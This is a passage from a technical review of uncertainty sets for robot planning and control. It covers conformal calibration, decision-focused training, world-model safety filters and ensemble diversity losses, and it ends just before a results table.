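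Some errors in predicted prices do not affect the battery's profit. Suppose it buys one unit of energy at a price of 30 and sells it at 80, for a profit of 50. If every price is 20 higher than predicted, the profit is still 50. An error that raises or lowers all prices by the same amount therefore has no effect on a plan that sells as much as it buys, but an error in the difference between night and evening prices changes the profit. A penalty on the set's volume does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

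The portfolio problem uses synthetic data. The outcome is each asset's return, and the decision is how to divide the money between the assets. In both problems, the baselines were two-stage methods, which first train the model to predict well, then calibrate its set and optimise the decision. Yeh and colleagues tested boxes, ellipsoids and the more general convex sets, and report that training for the decision consistently improved on the baselines. Since both kinds of method end with a conformal step at the same target coverage, lower average coverage is unlikely to explain the gain.

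A decision-based loss does not always perform best, however. Preciado compared two equally complex corrections to the forecasts of a simulated predictive controller. One used the directions to which the chosen plan was sensitive, and the other was a generic regression on the context. The decision-based correction reduced expected cost by 2.590% and the generic one by 3.239%, and the generic one was better in all 200 repetitions of the calibration. Preciado corrected forecasts that were already trained and did not train uncertainty sets, so this result does not contradict Yeh and colleagues. It shows why decision-based methods need to be compared with a strong conventional baseline.

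Yeh (2026) describes the first part of his thesis, which includes work on learned uncertainty sets, as a study of batch problems with one-shot decisions. A small battery's trades do not change tomorrow's prices, so we can use recorded prices to calculate what any other plan would have cost. But a robot's next state depends on its action, and its records contain only the results of the actions it took. Its dynamics are also rarely linear in the way the assumed cost function requires. Even the gap example falls outside the assumptions, because whether the robot hits a wall depends on its unknown position.

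### What the last calibration protects

The conformal guarantee holds for any model, so a poor regulariser makes the final set larger or badly shaped, but average coverage stays at or above the stated level if the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data. The planner's worst-case cost is then valid too, so with 90% coverage, the actual cost exceeds it at most 10% of the time.

Calibrating a model's overall coverage does not guarantee its coverage in a particular situation. Suppose a robot spends half its time near gaps and half in the open, and its position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in both places. One model predicts this correctly. In another, a regulariser has reduced the predicted standard deviation to 0.05 m near gaps, where a narrow set is most useful. An engineer then uses a large dataset to calibrate both models to 90% overall coverage.

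| Quantity | Correct model | Overconfident near gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier on the claimed standard deviation | 1.64 | 2.61 |
| Half-width near gaps | 0.16 m | 0.13 m |
| Half-width in the open | 0.16 m | 0.26 m |
| Average half-width | 0.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Coverage near gaps | 90% | 81% |
| Coverage in the open | 90% | 99% |
| Average coverage | 90% | 90% |

Calibration has raised the multiplier in response to the overconfidence, but the increase applies everywhere. The set is now wider than necessary in the open and still too small near gaps. An engineer who looked only at average coverage and the number of feasible plans might prefer the overconfident model.

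Training on the decision loss can encourage or discourage sets that are narrow near gaps and miss too often there. A heavy penalty for collisions raises the training loss of a model with such sets, but if the loss contains only travel time, narrow sets near gaps can lower it.

Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss, so an error 1 cm outside the set counts the same as one 1 m outside it. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) addresses this by training a model end to end while controlling a measure of tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. Its guarantee still requires that the losses be exchangeable and change in only one direction as the user makes the system more cautious.

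Exchangeability is a much stronger assumption when the planner's actions affect the outcome. Suppose a planner compares ten actions, and the 90% set for each action misses independently of the others. The chance that at least one set misses is 65%. The planner picks the action with the best predicted result, which may be one whose result the model overestimates. In the worst case, it picks an action whose set misses whenever there is one, and coverage for the chosen action falls to 35%. The planner's search can therefore lower coverage even if every set was correctly calibrated beforehand.

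Researchers who use conformal sets for robots have to assume that this problem does not arise, or limit it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), for example, assumes that errors during closed-loop control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, it takes calibration data from randomised runs with varied starting states and goals, and keeps the planner in a region that these data cover.

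A calibration result can become invalid when the frequency of different situations changes. Preciado studies this with a fixed model and controller. For example, errors at high and low speeds may cancel on average, then stop cancelling when high speeds become more common. He certifies the forecasts for a range of such changes, but only if the distribution of outcomes in each situation stays the same. His certificates do not cover arbitrary changes caused by the controller.

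### A dynamics model trained together with its controller

Recent work on robust control often keeps training and calibration separate. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2026), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, predict the matrices of a linear system, build a conformal set around them and then find a controller for the whole set. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) fits a neural dynamics model by squared error and calibrates its error bound afterwards.

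*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to end-to-end training. The method controls the heating of a simulated four-storey apartment building. A transformer network predicts the temperatures of eight zones and the building's electricity use. Another network, the control policy, sets four thermostats every 15 minutes. The aim is to keep every zone between 19 and 24 °C while buying electricity when it is cheap.

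The training loss combines the one-step prediction error, the prediction error over many steps, violations of the constraints, and the cost of electricity. The constraint and cost terms come from trajectories that the model predicts, because the records don't include what would have happened under other thermostat settings.

This lets the dynamics model lower the predicted bill simply by predicting that the building will use less electricity. Xu and colleagues count negative predictions of electricity use as zero, so that physically impossible values cannot lower the bill further. The model could still predict values that are possible but too low, and the prediction losses have to prevent that. Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating each decision at the recorded outcome.

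Xu and colleagues add two protections. They train the dynamics model on prediction alone until it stops improving before starting joint training. During joint training, they compare the gradient of the one-step prediction loss with the gradient of the other terms. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the other terms' gradient that would make one-step predictions worse.

To handle the remaining errors, Xu and colleagues run the model forward from recorded starting points with the recorded thermostat settings. For each future step, they take the largest temperature error among the eight zones in each run and use the conformal quantile of these errors as a safety margin. Predicted temperatures must stay at least this far inside both ends of the comfort range, which is 5 °C wide, so a margin above 2.5 °C leaves no allowed temperature. They found that an empty range was harder to avoid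 with longer predictions, and that stronger training on multi-step prediction helped.

After every pass through the training data, Xu and colleagues recompute the margins from validation data. The margins are fixed within each pass, so the loss does not reward the model directly for reducing them. They compute the final margins from separate calibration data after freezing both networks.

With joint training, the average margin for the first step was 31.0% smaller than with the conventional method, which trains the dynamics model first and then keeps it fixed. This is good evidence of a better model, because the margin is a quantile of measured errors on held-out data, so making the model more confident would not by itself reduce it. It is less clear whether the control objective caused the improvement, because joint training also adds the multi-step prediction loss to the dynamics model's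 updates, which could explain some or all of the gain.

Xu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the probability that the building satisfies its constraints after the next action. They take the fraction of a separate set of scenarios in which the predicted next state satisfies the tightened constraints, then subtract the margin's error rate $\alpha$ and an allowance for the limited number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, no failures, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the bound would be about 0.86.

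The median bound was 0 under the conventional method and 0.814 under joint training. A bound of 0 guarantees nothing, but it does not mean the controller failed. In a simulated stress test over a cold January week, adding the margins eliminated temperature violations under both methods. The 0.814 bound is weak for continuous operation because it applies to a single 15-minute step. Over the 672 steps in a week, it allows about 125 violations on average.

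The bound also requires the errors in operation to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration runs use recorded thermostat settings, while the trained policy chooses its own to save money. If the policy heats the apartments before prices rise and the records contain few examples of this, the margins may be too small when the policy relies on them.

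## Setting the size of the set from held-out errors

The main alternative to shrinking an uncertainty set with a penalty is to leave the training loss unchanged and use conformal prediction to size the set from the trained dynamics model's held-out errors. As in the method of Yeh and colleagues, lowering the model's predicted uncertainty does not make the set smaller.

Global calibration uses one multiplier everywhere. In the earlier example of a model that was overconfident near gaps, this gave 81% coverage near gaps and 99% in the open. Local calibration computes a separate multiplier for each kind of situation. In the same example, the multiplier would rise from 2.61 to 3.29 near gaps and fall to 1.64 in the open. The set would then extend 0.16 m to each side and have 90% coverage in both places.

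### Calibrating for slippery ground

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) compares global and local calibration on a simulated robot that crosses slippery ground. The robot is a point that accelerates in a plane. Its model predicts the next position and velocity as a Gaussian distribution, which is exactly right on normal ground. On slippery ground, the robot moves 30% further at a given speed than the model predicts, and each push changes its velocity by 30% more. At 1 m/s, the robot moves an extra 1.5 cm in each 0.05-second step, about 14 times the standard deviation of the random noise in position. At 0.1 m/s, the extra distance is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

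Both kinds of calibration multiply the model's predicted covariance matrix by a factor $\xi$. The error score for a held-out transition is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state, measured in units of the predicted covariance. If the model were correct, this score would follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one for each component of the state. With a target coverage of 90%, the factor is

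$$\xi = \frac{q}{\chi^2_4(0.9)}$$

where $q$ is the conformal quantile of the scores. A value of 1 means that the model's own 90% ellipsoid already has the right size.

For local calibration, a decision tree sorts transitions into groups with similar errors by comparing their inputs with thresholds, and each group gets its own $\xi$. The inputs are the robot's velocity, its action and six numbers that a neural network extracts from a view of the ground ahead. Marques and Berenson built the tree with 70% of the data and calibrated with the other 30%, because the conformal guarantee requires calibration data that wasn't used to form the groups.

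OCULAR uses the robot's view ahead rather than its position, so its calibration can carry over to a new map. For each map, the researchers calibrated OCULAR only with data from the other three. Their earlier method, LUCCa, uses position and needs data from the map itself. The table gives the results across the four maps and compares each set's volume with that of an ideal set, the smallest ellipsoid with the same centre and proportions that has 90% coverage.

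| Calibration | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Volume relative to ideal, normal ground | Volume relative to ideal, slippery ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Global | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Local, LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| Local, OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

The global factor produced a set that was too large on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. Because the state has four components, a set with 50 times the ideal volume is about 2.7 times as wide in each direction. Local calibration produced sets close to the ideal size on both.

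On slippery ground, the ideal set has about 50 times the volume of the uncalibrated one. The random noise is the same on both kinds of ground, so a model that had learned how the robot slides would need only the smaller, uncalibrated set. Local calibration gives an inaccurate model a set of the right size, but removing the factor of 50 would require a more accurate model.

### How an oversized set led to collisions

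Marques and Berenson then had the robot plan its way through each map 30 times. A run succeeded if the robot reached all its subgoals without a collision.

| Calibration | Map S | Map L | Map H | Map U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Global | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Local, velocity and action only | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
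| Local, LUCCa | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Local, OCULAR | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Without calibration, the robot gained too much speed on slippery ground and often crashed. Global calibration enlarged the sets but did even worse. According to Marques and Berenson, the sets were so large that every plan the planner sampled appeared to collide. The robot then chased the goal and avoided obstacles poorly.

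The planner's scoring rule explains this behaviour. At every step, the planner samples 2,048 action sequences. It scores each by its distance from the goal and the size of its predicted sets, and adds a penalty of 1,000 for every step at which the set touches a known obstacle. Suppose one plan runs into a wall and ends 1 m from the goal, while another goes around it and ends 1.5 m from the goal. With a set of the right size, only the plan that hits the wall gets the penalty, so the planner goes around. With an oversized set, both plans get the penalty at every step, so the penalties cancel out and the planner picks the plan that hits the wall because it ends closer to the goal.

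An oversized set is therefore not always safe. In the earlier gap example, the robot stayed still because its planner treated safety as a strict requirement. The planner here, like Shen and Chou's, only penalises violations, so it acts even if every option looks unsafe. Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter avoids this problem by falling back on the last good plan.

The planner's one-step sets grow very quickly when extended to a longer plan, because it multiplies the covariance by $\xi$ at each step and starts the next step from the enlarged covariance. The volumes in the table imply a global $\xi$ of about 7. By the end of a nine-step plan, the noise from the first step alone would have a standard deviation of well over a metre, while the robot's sensor has a range of only 0.65 m. Marques and Berenson warn that this repeated scaling can make all plans infeasible if the horizon is long.

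Set size alone does not explain the collisions, however. The local variant without the view ahead had even larger sets on normal ground, 58 to 61 times the ideal volume, yet it succeeded in all 120 runs. Its $\xi$ depended on velocity and action, so the planner could probably shrink the sets by slowing down, and the robot did move slowly on both kinds of ground. With a global factor, the planner can't shrink the sets this way. The global factor's low coverage on slippery ground may also have caused some of the collisions.

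The global factor also failed in every run of a more realistic simulation, with a camera and three snow-covered road junctions. At one junction, all 30 runs timed out because the robot got stuck in a narrow passage. At another, 20% of runs timed out and the rest ended in collisions. At the third, all 30 runs ended in collisions, although average coverage was 99.8% on normal ground and 93.0% on ice, both above the target. Marques and Berenson attribute these collisions to excessive speed on ice. Average coverage could be high despite this problem because the model's error grows with speed and the coverage test used a narrower range of speeds than the calibration data. LUCCa and OCULAR succeeded in all 90 runs.

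For each group of transitions, OCULAR guarantees that the set contains the next state with at least 90% probability if new transitions are exchangeable with the calibration data. This requires ice to be equally slippery on every map and the robot to identify and locate obstacles correctly. The guarantee covers only one step because the planner has to estimate what the robot will see at later steps of a plan.

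The calibration data came from a regular grid of positions, velocities and actions, whereas a planner chooses particular actions. Sorting the data into groups reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. Small groups also make coverage less certain. In the main simulation, the tree needed at least 300 transitions per group, which leaves about 130 for calibration. With 130 points, a group's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Marques and Berenson report that some settings of the tree and the image network led to coverage below the target.

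### Worst cases in a world model

The robot in these tests had known coordinates and a simple model of its motion. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) sets the size of an uncertainty set for robots that learn their dynamics from camera images. In a world model, an encoder network compresses images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.

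An uncertainty set is hard to define for latent states. An engineer can specify that wind will push a drone by at most 0.3 m/s, but the numbers in a latent state have no physical units. Two latent states can be close together even though one represents a physically impossible scene.

Seo and Bajcsy therefore define the set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model predicts the distribution $f$ for the next latent state, the set admits an alternative distribution $g$ only if

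$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log\frac{g(z')}{f(z')}\right] \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means $\Delta$ apart, the divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The set therefore allows larger shifts where the model already predicts a wide spread.

The error score is the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the distribution that the encoder produces once the next image is available. Because successive steps depend on each other, each held-out trajectory contributes only its largest score. The radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the conformal quantile of these maxima. With 1,000 trajectories and an error rate of 1%, it is the 991st smallest.

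A familiarity limit further restricts the set. A separate network scores how unlike the training data a latent state is, and each alternative distribution must assign only a small probability to states that score above a threshold. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the threshold to accept at least 99% of familiar states. They have no calibration data for unfamiliar states, so they cannot guarantee that the limit rejects impossible ones.

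The planner treats the problem as a game in which one network searches the set for the most harmful transition and another searches for the action that works best against it. Seo and Bajcsy use the result as a safety filter, which overrides the robot's usual controller when a failure would otherwise become unavoidable in the worst case.

### Shape, familiarity and radius on the Dubins car

Seo and Bajcsy tested the parts of this set separately on a simulated Dubins car, which drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. The car has to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. In one version, the steering command randomly reverses direction, and in the other, the car drifts at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis.

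The world model learned only from images, but the researchers knew the true equations, so they could calculate which of 125,000 combinations of position and heading were truly unsafe. A combination was unsafe if the worst disturbances would cause a crash however the car steered. The table shows how often each version of the set led to a wrong judgement.

| Uncertainty set | Safe states judged unsafe, reversed steering | Unsafe states judged safe, reversed steering | Safe states judged unsafe, drift | Unsafe states judged safe, drift |
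| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No familiarity limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Half the radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Straight-line distance instead of KL | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Without the familiarity limit, the search for the worst case could select physically impossible transitions, so the filter rejected many safe states. This happened even though the set's radius was calibrated, because calibration ensures that the set is large enough to contain the truth but does not keep impossible transitions out of it.

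The filter's accuracy was sensitive to the radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling it allows shifts only about 41% larger if the spread stays the same, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. Yet in the drift version, doubling it raised the share of safe states judged unsafe from 2.3% to 73.3%. Halving it made the filter miss 27.1% of the unsafe states. The calibrated value was a good compromise in both versions and required no tuning against the true answer.

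The version with straight-line distance also had a calibrated radius, but it was far too cautious with reversed steering and missed a quarter of the unsafe states with drift. Seo and Bajcsy explain that straight-line distance can admit impossible states close to the prediction and exclude plausible ones further away.

These percentages describe judgements about states, not driving results. In a separate driving test, a filter that planned for the average outcome had failure rates of 11.4% with reversed steering and 21.8% with drift. The full method reduced these to 3.8% and 2.1%. Seo and Bajcsy also tried drawing ten possible next states from the model and planning for the worst of them. The failure rates were 6.1% and 3.4%, higher than the full method's, because a small sample can miss rare but harmful outcomes.

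A harder simulation provides more evidence that an oversized set can fail to protect a robot. An arm had to tilt one block so that a second would slide off it onto a third, and the sliding block's mass and friction varied. Without a filter, one controller succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. With the full method, it succeeded in 73% and failed in 19%. When the familiarity limit was removed from the full method, it never succeeded and still failed in 43% of runs. Another controller also never succeeded without the limit, but it failed in 11% of runs, compared with 42% without any filter.

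A real robot arm serving a fried egg from a spatula chose among eight candidate motions by comparing their worst plausible outcomes. It succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 35% before. Without the familiarity limit, the model predicted failure even for safe motions, so its predictions did little to help the robot choose. The penalties in Marques and Berenson's planner stopped being useful for the same reason.

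In the Dubins car tests, the conformal guarantee gives at least a 99% probability that every transition in a new trajectory stays within the KL radius, provided the trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Seo and Bajcsy prove that the filter never overestimates safety if, in addition, the set contains the true latent dynamics and the search finds the exact worst case.

The filter changes how the robot moves, so new trajectories may differ from those used for calibration. The search penalises violations of the limits on KL divergence and familiarity rather than strictly enforcing those limits, and it may miss the worst transition. It also cannot find an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. On the real arm, the researchers had only 50 calibration trajectories, which can support a stated probability of at most 98%.

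Covering a whole trajectory with one radius also makes the set larger, because the hardest moment determines its size at all the easier ones. The KL divergence compensates for this only where the model's predicted spread reflects its real errors. Seo and Bajcsy suggest input-dependent calibration as a possible improvement.

### Error bounds that change with the plan

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* describes error bounds that vary continuously with the state and action. After fitting the dynamics model, the researchers train another network to predict a covariance matrix for its errors. This matrix determines the shape of the ellipsoidal bound, and a weighted conformal step sets its radius. A calibration point at distance $d$ from the planned state and action gets the weight $\rho^d$, where $\rho$ is at most 1, so errors at nearby states and actions count most.

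The error at the planned point is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it a weight of 1. If too few calibration points are nearby, the planned point's share of the total weight exceeds the allowed error rate and the bound becomes infinite. In the experiments, the allowed error rate is 0.1/15 for each step of a 15-step plan, so the weights of the calibration points must add up to at least 149 for the bound to be finite.

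The planner uses system level synthesis, which optimises the planned path and the feedback controller together. For a linear approximation of the dynamics, any deviation from the path is the sum of the effects of earlier errors, so the planner can calculate how a different controller or route would change the reachable tube. It penalises large tubes and distance from the calibration data, which steers the robot towards regions where the model is accurate. In one test, a simulated car took a longer route that stayed closer to the calibration data, with smaller tubes and lower prediction errors. After each step, the controller adds the observed error to the calibration data and updates the bounds.

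There is little evidence that the full method outperforms fixed bounds. In a test where a car crossed unfamiliar ground with different friction, the full method had no failures in ten runs, while a version with a fixed ball-shaped bound failed once and ordinary MPC failed twice. The full method's minimum distance from the obstacle averaged 1.46 m, compared with 1.38 m for the ball. But with only ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. In a quadcopter simulation, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and ordinary MPC in four, but there are no results for the fixed bound.

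Another test shows that bounds updated online can fail at first on unfamiliar ground, when they matter most. When the car started on such ground, the model's errors initially lay outside the ellipsoid and gradually returned inside as new data arrived. The bounds recovered faster with 2,250 initial calibration points than with 4,250, probably because new errors had more influence in the smaller dataset.

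The guarantee covers a full 15-step plan. With a probability of 90% minus a correction, every one-step error stays within its bound and the robot satisfies all its constraints. The correction is larger when the calibration data are far away or the tube is wide. To calculate it, an engineer has to assume a limit on how quickly the distribution of errors can change between states. Adding new data during operation may violate the proof's assumption that the calibration data are independent of the robot's path. The implementation also leaves out the error from the linear approximation.

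Replanning weakens the guarantee further, because each new plan adds the error rate of its first step, 0.1/15, to the bound on the total risk. After 150 plans, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, even if the correction is zero.

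## Losses that make a model less certain or more responsive

A penalty on set size makes sense if learned models overstate their uncertainty, but some researchers see the opposite problem. Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker (2024), in *UDUC*, argue that ensemble members can agree too much. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, argue that learned models can respond too weakly to a robot's actions. Both groups add a term to the training loss that pushes predictions apart.

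### Why the members of an ensemble may agree

A probabilistic ensemble consists of several neural networks, often five to ten, that all predict the next state. Each network $b$ outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The networks start from different random weights, and Zhang and colleagues train each one on its own random resample of the data. For one state variable and $B$ networks with average prediction $\mu$, the variance of the combined prediction is

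$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the aleatoric part. The second measures how much the networks disagree. Researchers treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty because networks that fit the same data can still differ where data are scarce.

Ensembles remain common, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes them as a particularly successful kind of dynamics model. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) widens its predictions where members disagree, and treats the disagreement as genuine because each member has its own resample. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates simulated experience only where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. This rule does not exclude wrong predictions on which the members agree.

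Mode collapse happens when ensemble members converge to similar predictions. The evidence on how often it happens is mixed and comes mostly from outside robotics. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found that independently trained graph networks made overly similar predictions, and that using ten members instead of five hardly helped. But they link this to the way graph networks average information between neighbouring nodes, and note that random starting weights usually give enough diversity in other networks. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) also reports that ensemble diversity collapsed during training.

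### The UDUC loss

UDUC stands for uncertainty-driven robust control. Its loss starts from the negative log-likelihood that ensembles normally minimise. For a possible next state $x$, this is, up to constants,

$$\ell_b(x) = (\mu_b-x)^\top\Sigma_b^{-1}(\mu_b-x) + \log\det\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance that network $b$ predicts. Zhang and colleagues add a term borrowed from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell a true example from false ones. Here the true example is the recorded next state $s'$. The false ones are next states sampled from the other members, plus one from an older copy of network $b$ itself. If $X$ contains all these states, the loss is

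$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UDUC}} = \ell_b(s') + \log\sum_{x\in X}\exp\left(-\frac{\ell_b(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

The second term rises when network $b$ assigns a high likelihood to the other members' predictions, so it penalises each network for agreeing with the rest. The temperature $\tau$ controls the strength of this penalty.

A small example shows how much $\tau$ matters. Suppose the recorded next state is 0, the only false example is another member's prediction of 1, and the network being trained has a fixed standard deviation of 1.

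| Predicted mean | Usual loss | UDUC loss, $\tau = 1$ | UDUC loss, $\tau = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (agrees with the other member) | 1 | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| −1 (wrong in the other direction) | 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 |

With $\tau = 10$, the best prediction is about −0.05, so being different reduces the network's accuracy very little. With $\tau = 1$, the loss is lower at −1 than at the correct answer, and it keeps falling as the prediction moves further away. In a larger ensemble, members on both sides of the correct answer would partly cancel this push.

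Zhang and colleagues also interpret the loss as robust optimisation, which means choosing a model or plan that works for every system in a set. They show that minimising the loss is equivalent, under some approximations, to minimising

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}[\ell_b] + \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ens}}[-\ell_b] - \max_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[-\ell_b]\right)$$

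The three averages are over next states from the training system, from the ensemble and from a possible test system $T$. The test system must stay within a KL divergence $\eta$ of the training system, where $\eta$ is approximately the variance of $\ell_b$ divided by $2\tau^2$. If the variance stays the same, halving $\tau$ quadruples $\eta$. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a lower temperature as increasing robustness but reducing accuracy on the training system.

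However, the formula does not give a worst-case guarantee, because the maximum selects the nearby system that the network already predicts best rather than the one it predicts worst. The evidence for robustness therefore has to come from experiments.

### Tests on altered robots

The main experiments used a simulated two-legged walker, which had to stand or walk, and a simulated humanoid, which had to walk. In each task, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a control policy on experience generated by the ensemble. All the training data came from one version of the robot. Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on versions of the robot with altered physical properties, trying 20 values for each property.

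| Robot | Property | Training value | Test range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Walker | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Walker | Contact friction | 0.7 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| Humanoid | Head size | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Humanoid | Contact friction | 1.0 | 0.01 to 2.5 |
| Humanoid | Joint damping | 1.0 | 0.05 to 1.2 |

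The three baselines used the same algorithm with an ordinary ensemble, a penalty on large network weights, or an earlier diversity penalty that acts only on the members' mean predictions. Returns (total reward per run) fell for every method as the robot differed more from its training version. UDUC had the highest return for most altered robots, and its advantage was clearest for the walker's joint damping and the humanoid's head size. The other two penalties helped in only a few cases and sometimes made the policy less robust. Zhang and colleagues show the returns as graphs and summarise each graph by the average return over the test range, which can be high even if the robot fails at one end.

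On the unaltered robots, all methods ended training with almost the same return, although UDUC learned more slowly at first on the walker. The returns were similar partly because Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of each penalty until performance on the unaltered robot dropped, so the settings they chose reduced it only slightly.

In a simpler test, a cart balances a pole. Each of nine ensemble members used the correct equation of motion with its own estimate of the pole's mass and length, and the extra diversity was in these estimates. Although all the data came from a pole with mass 0.1 and length 1, some members trained with the UDUC loss settled on masses about eight times too large and lengths about twice too large. The resulting controller performed better on heavier and longer poles than one based on an ordinary ensemble.

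The ordinary members' agreement was justified here, because the data came from a single pole and the members had the correct equation. UDUC's extra spread allows for a different pole, not for uncertainty left by the data. The right size for an uncertainty set depends on which systems it has to cover. A planner that guards against every UDUC member will be over-conservative if the robot only ever balances the original pole, but the ordinary ensemble is too narrow if the pole may change.

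Zhang and colleagues don't build a set with a stated coverage. Their controllers pick a member at random for each predicted step instead of planning for the worst one, so the pole's mass can change from step to step within a simulated run. The resulting errors partly cancel, whereas errors from a fixed wrong mass would not cancel in this way.

UDUC dates from May 2024, and there appears to be no independent replication or direct follow-up. It differs from the "uncertainty set regularizer" in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022), which regularises a value function (a prediction of future reward) to make a policy robust and does not shrink an uncertainty set.

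### When different actions lead to the same prediction

Like Seo and Bajcsy, Yu and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated Dubins car that has to avoid a round obstacle. At every step, the car can turn by up to 3.6 degrees in either direction, however close it is to the obstacle.

The training data contained no collisions, so near the obstacle they included many images but only the few steering commands that kept the car safe. They gave little evidence of what other commands would do there, and the model predicted nearly the same next latent state for all of them. Yu and colleagues compared these predictions with simulated outcomes and found that the model underestimated the effect of even small steering changes.

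This can cause the methods that robots use to detect unfamiliar transitions to fail. Yu and colleagues tested three such methods. The first measures how far a predicted latent state is from the nearest predictions for the training data. The second, flow matching, learns to transform familiar predictions into a standard Gaussian and checks how well a new prediction fits that Gaussian after the same transformation. The third measures how much the predictions of ten networks differ. A conformal threshold then accepts at least 90% of familiar transitions but, like Seo and Bajcsy's familiarity limit, may also accept unfamiliar ones. If the model predicts a familiar outcome for a dangerous command, the detector may accept the transition.

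Yu and colleagues give a condition under which this must happen. Let $d$ be the difference between a new command and a demonstrated one. Suppose the true next latent state changes by at least $m d$, the model's prediction changes by at most $L d$ with $L < m$, and the detector's score changes by at most $K$ times the change in the prediction. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the model's error for the demonstrated command and $\gamma$ the amount by which that command's score is below the threshold. If these bounds hold for all the commands in question, the detector accepts every command with

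$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L} < d \le \frac{\gamma}{KL}$$

even though the prediction error exceeds $E$. For example, let $m = K = 1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $E = 0.35$. If $L = 0.2$, the detector accepts all commands with $d$ between 0.5 and 1 despite the large error. If $L = 0.6$, no value of $d$ satisfies the condition. The detector could still fail, but it is no longer certain to.

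Ensemble disagreement does not solve the problem. In some cases it fell as the steering moved further from the demonstrated command, because the members shared a bias. This was partly because Yu and colleagues trained the ten networks to imitate the world model's predictions rather than the real outcomes. An ensemble trained on the recorded transitions might disagree more, though it would have the same gaps in its data.

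### Restoring the response to actions

The regulariser of Yu and colleagues penalises a model whose prediction $F(z,u)$ changes too little with the action $u$ in latent state $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; g-\left\|\frac{\partial F(z,u)}{\partial u}\right\|_F^2\right)\right]$$

The norm sums the squared responses of every latent variable to every component of the action. The penalty is zero once this sum reaches the target $g$. The average covers only the transitions most similar to other training data (30% of them in the car simulation), because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could amplify errors. Training with the regulariser took about a fifth longer.

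The penalty sets the strength of the response but not its direction. A model in which steering left turned the car right could satisfy it, so the model has to learn the direction through the ordinary prediction loss, from the few commands in the data. The engineer in effect assumes that actions matter, and has to guess how much because the data don't determine the right value of $g$.

Yu and colleagues used the detectors as safety filters for a controller that chose random commands. The filter replaced a rejected command with the most familiar alternative it sampled. A run succeeded if the robot stayed safe. A violation is an executed transition that the detector classifies as unfamiliar, which can happen when even the most familiar alternative is above the threshold. Each cell gives the result without the regulariser, then with it.

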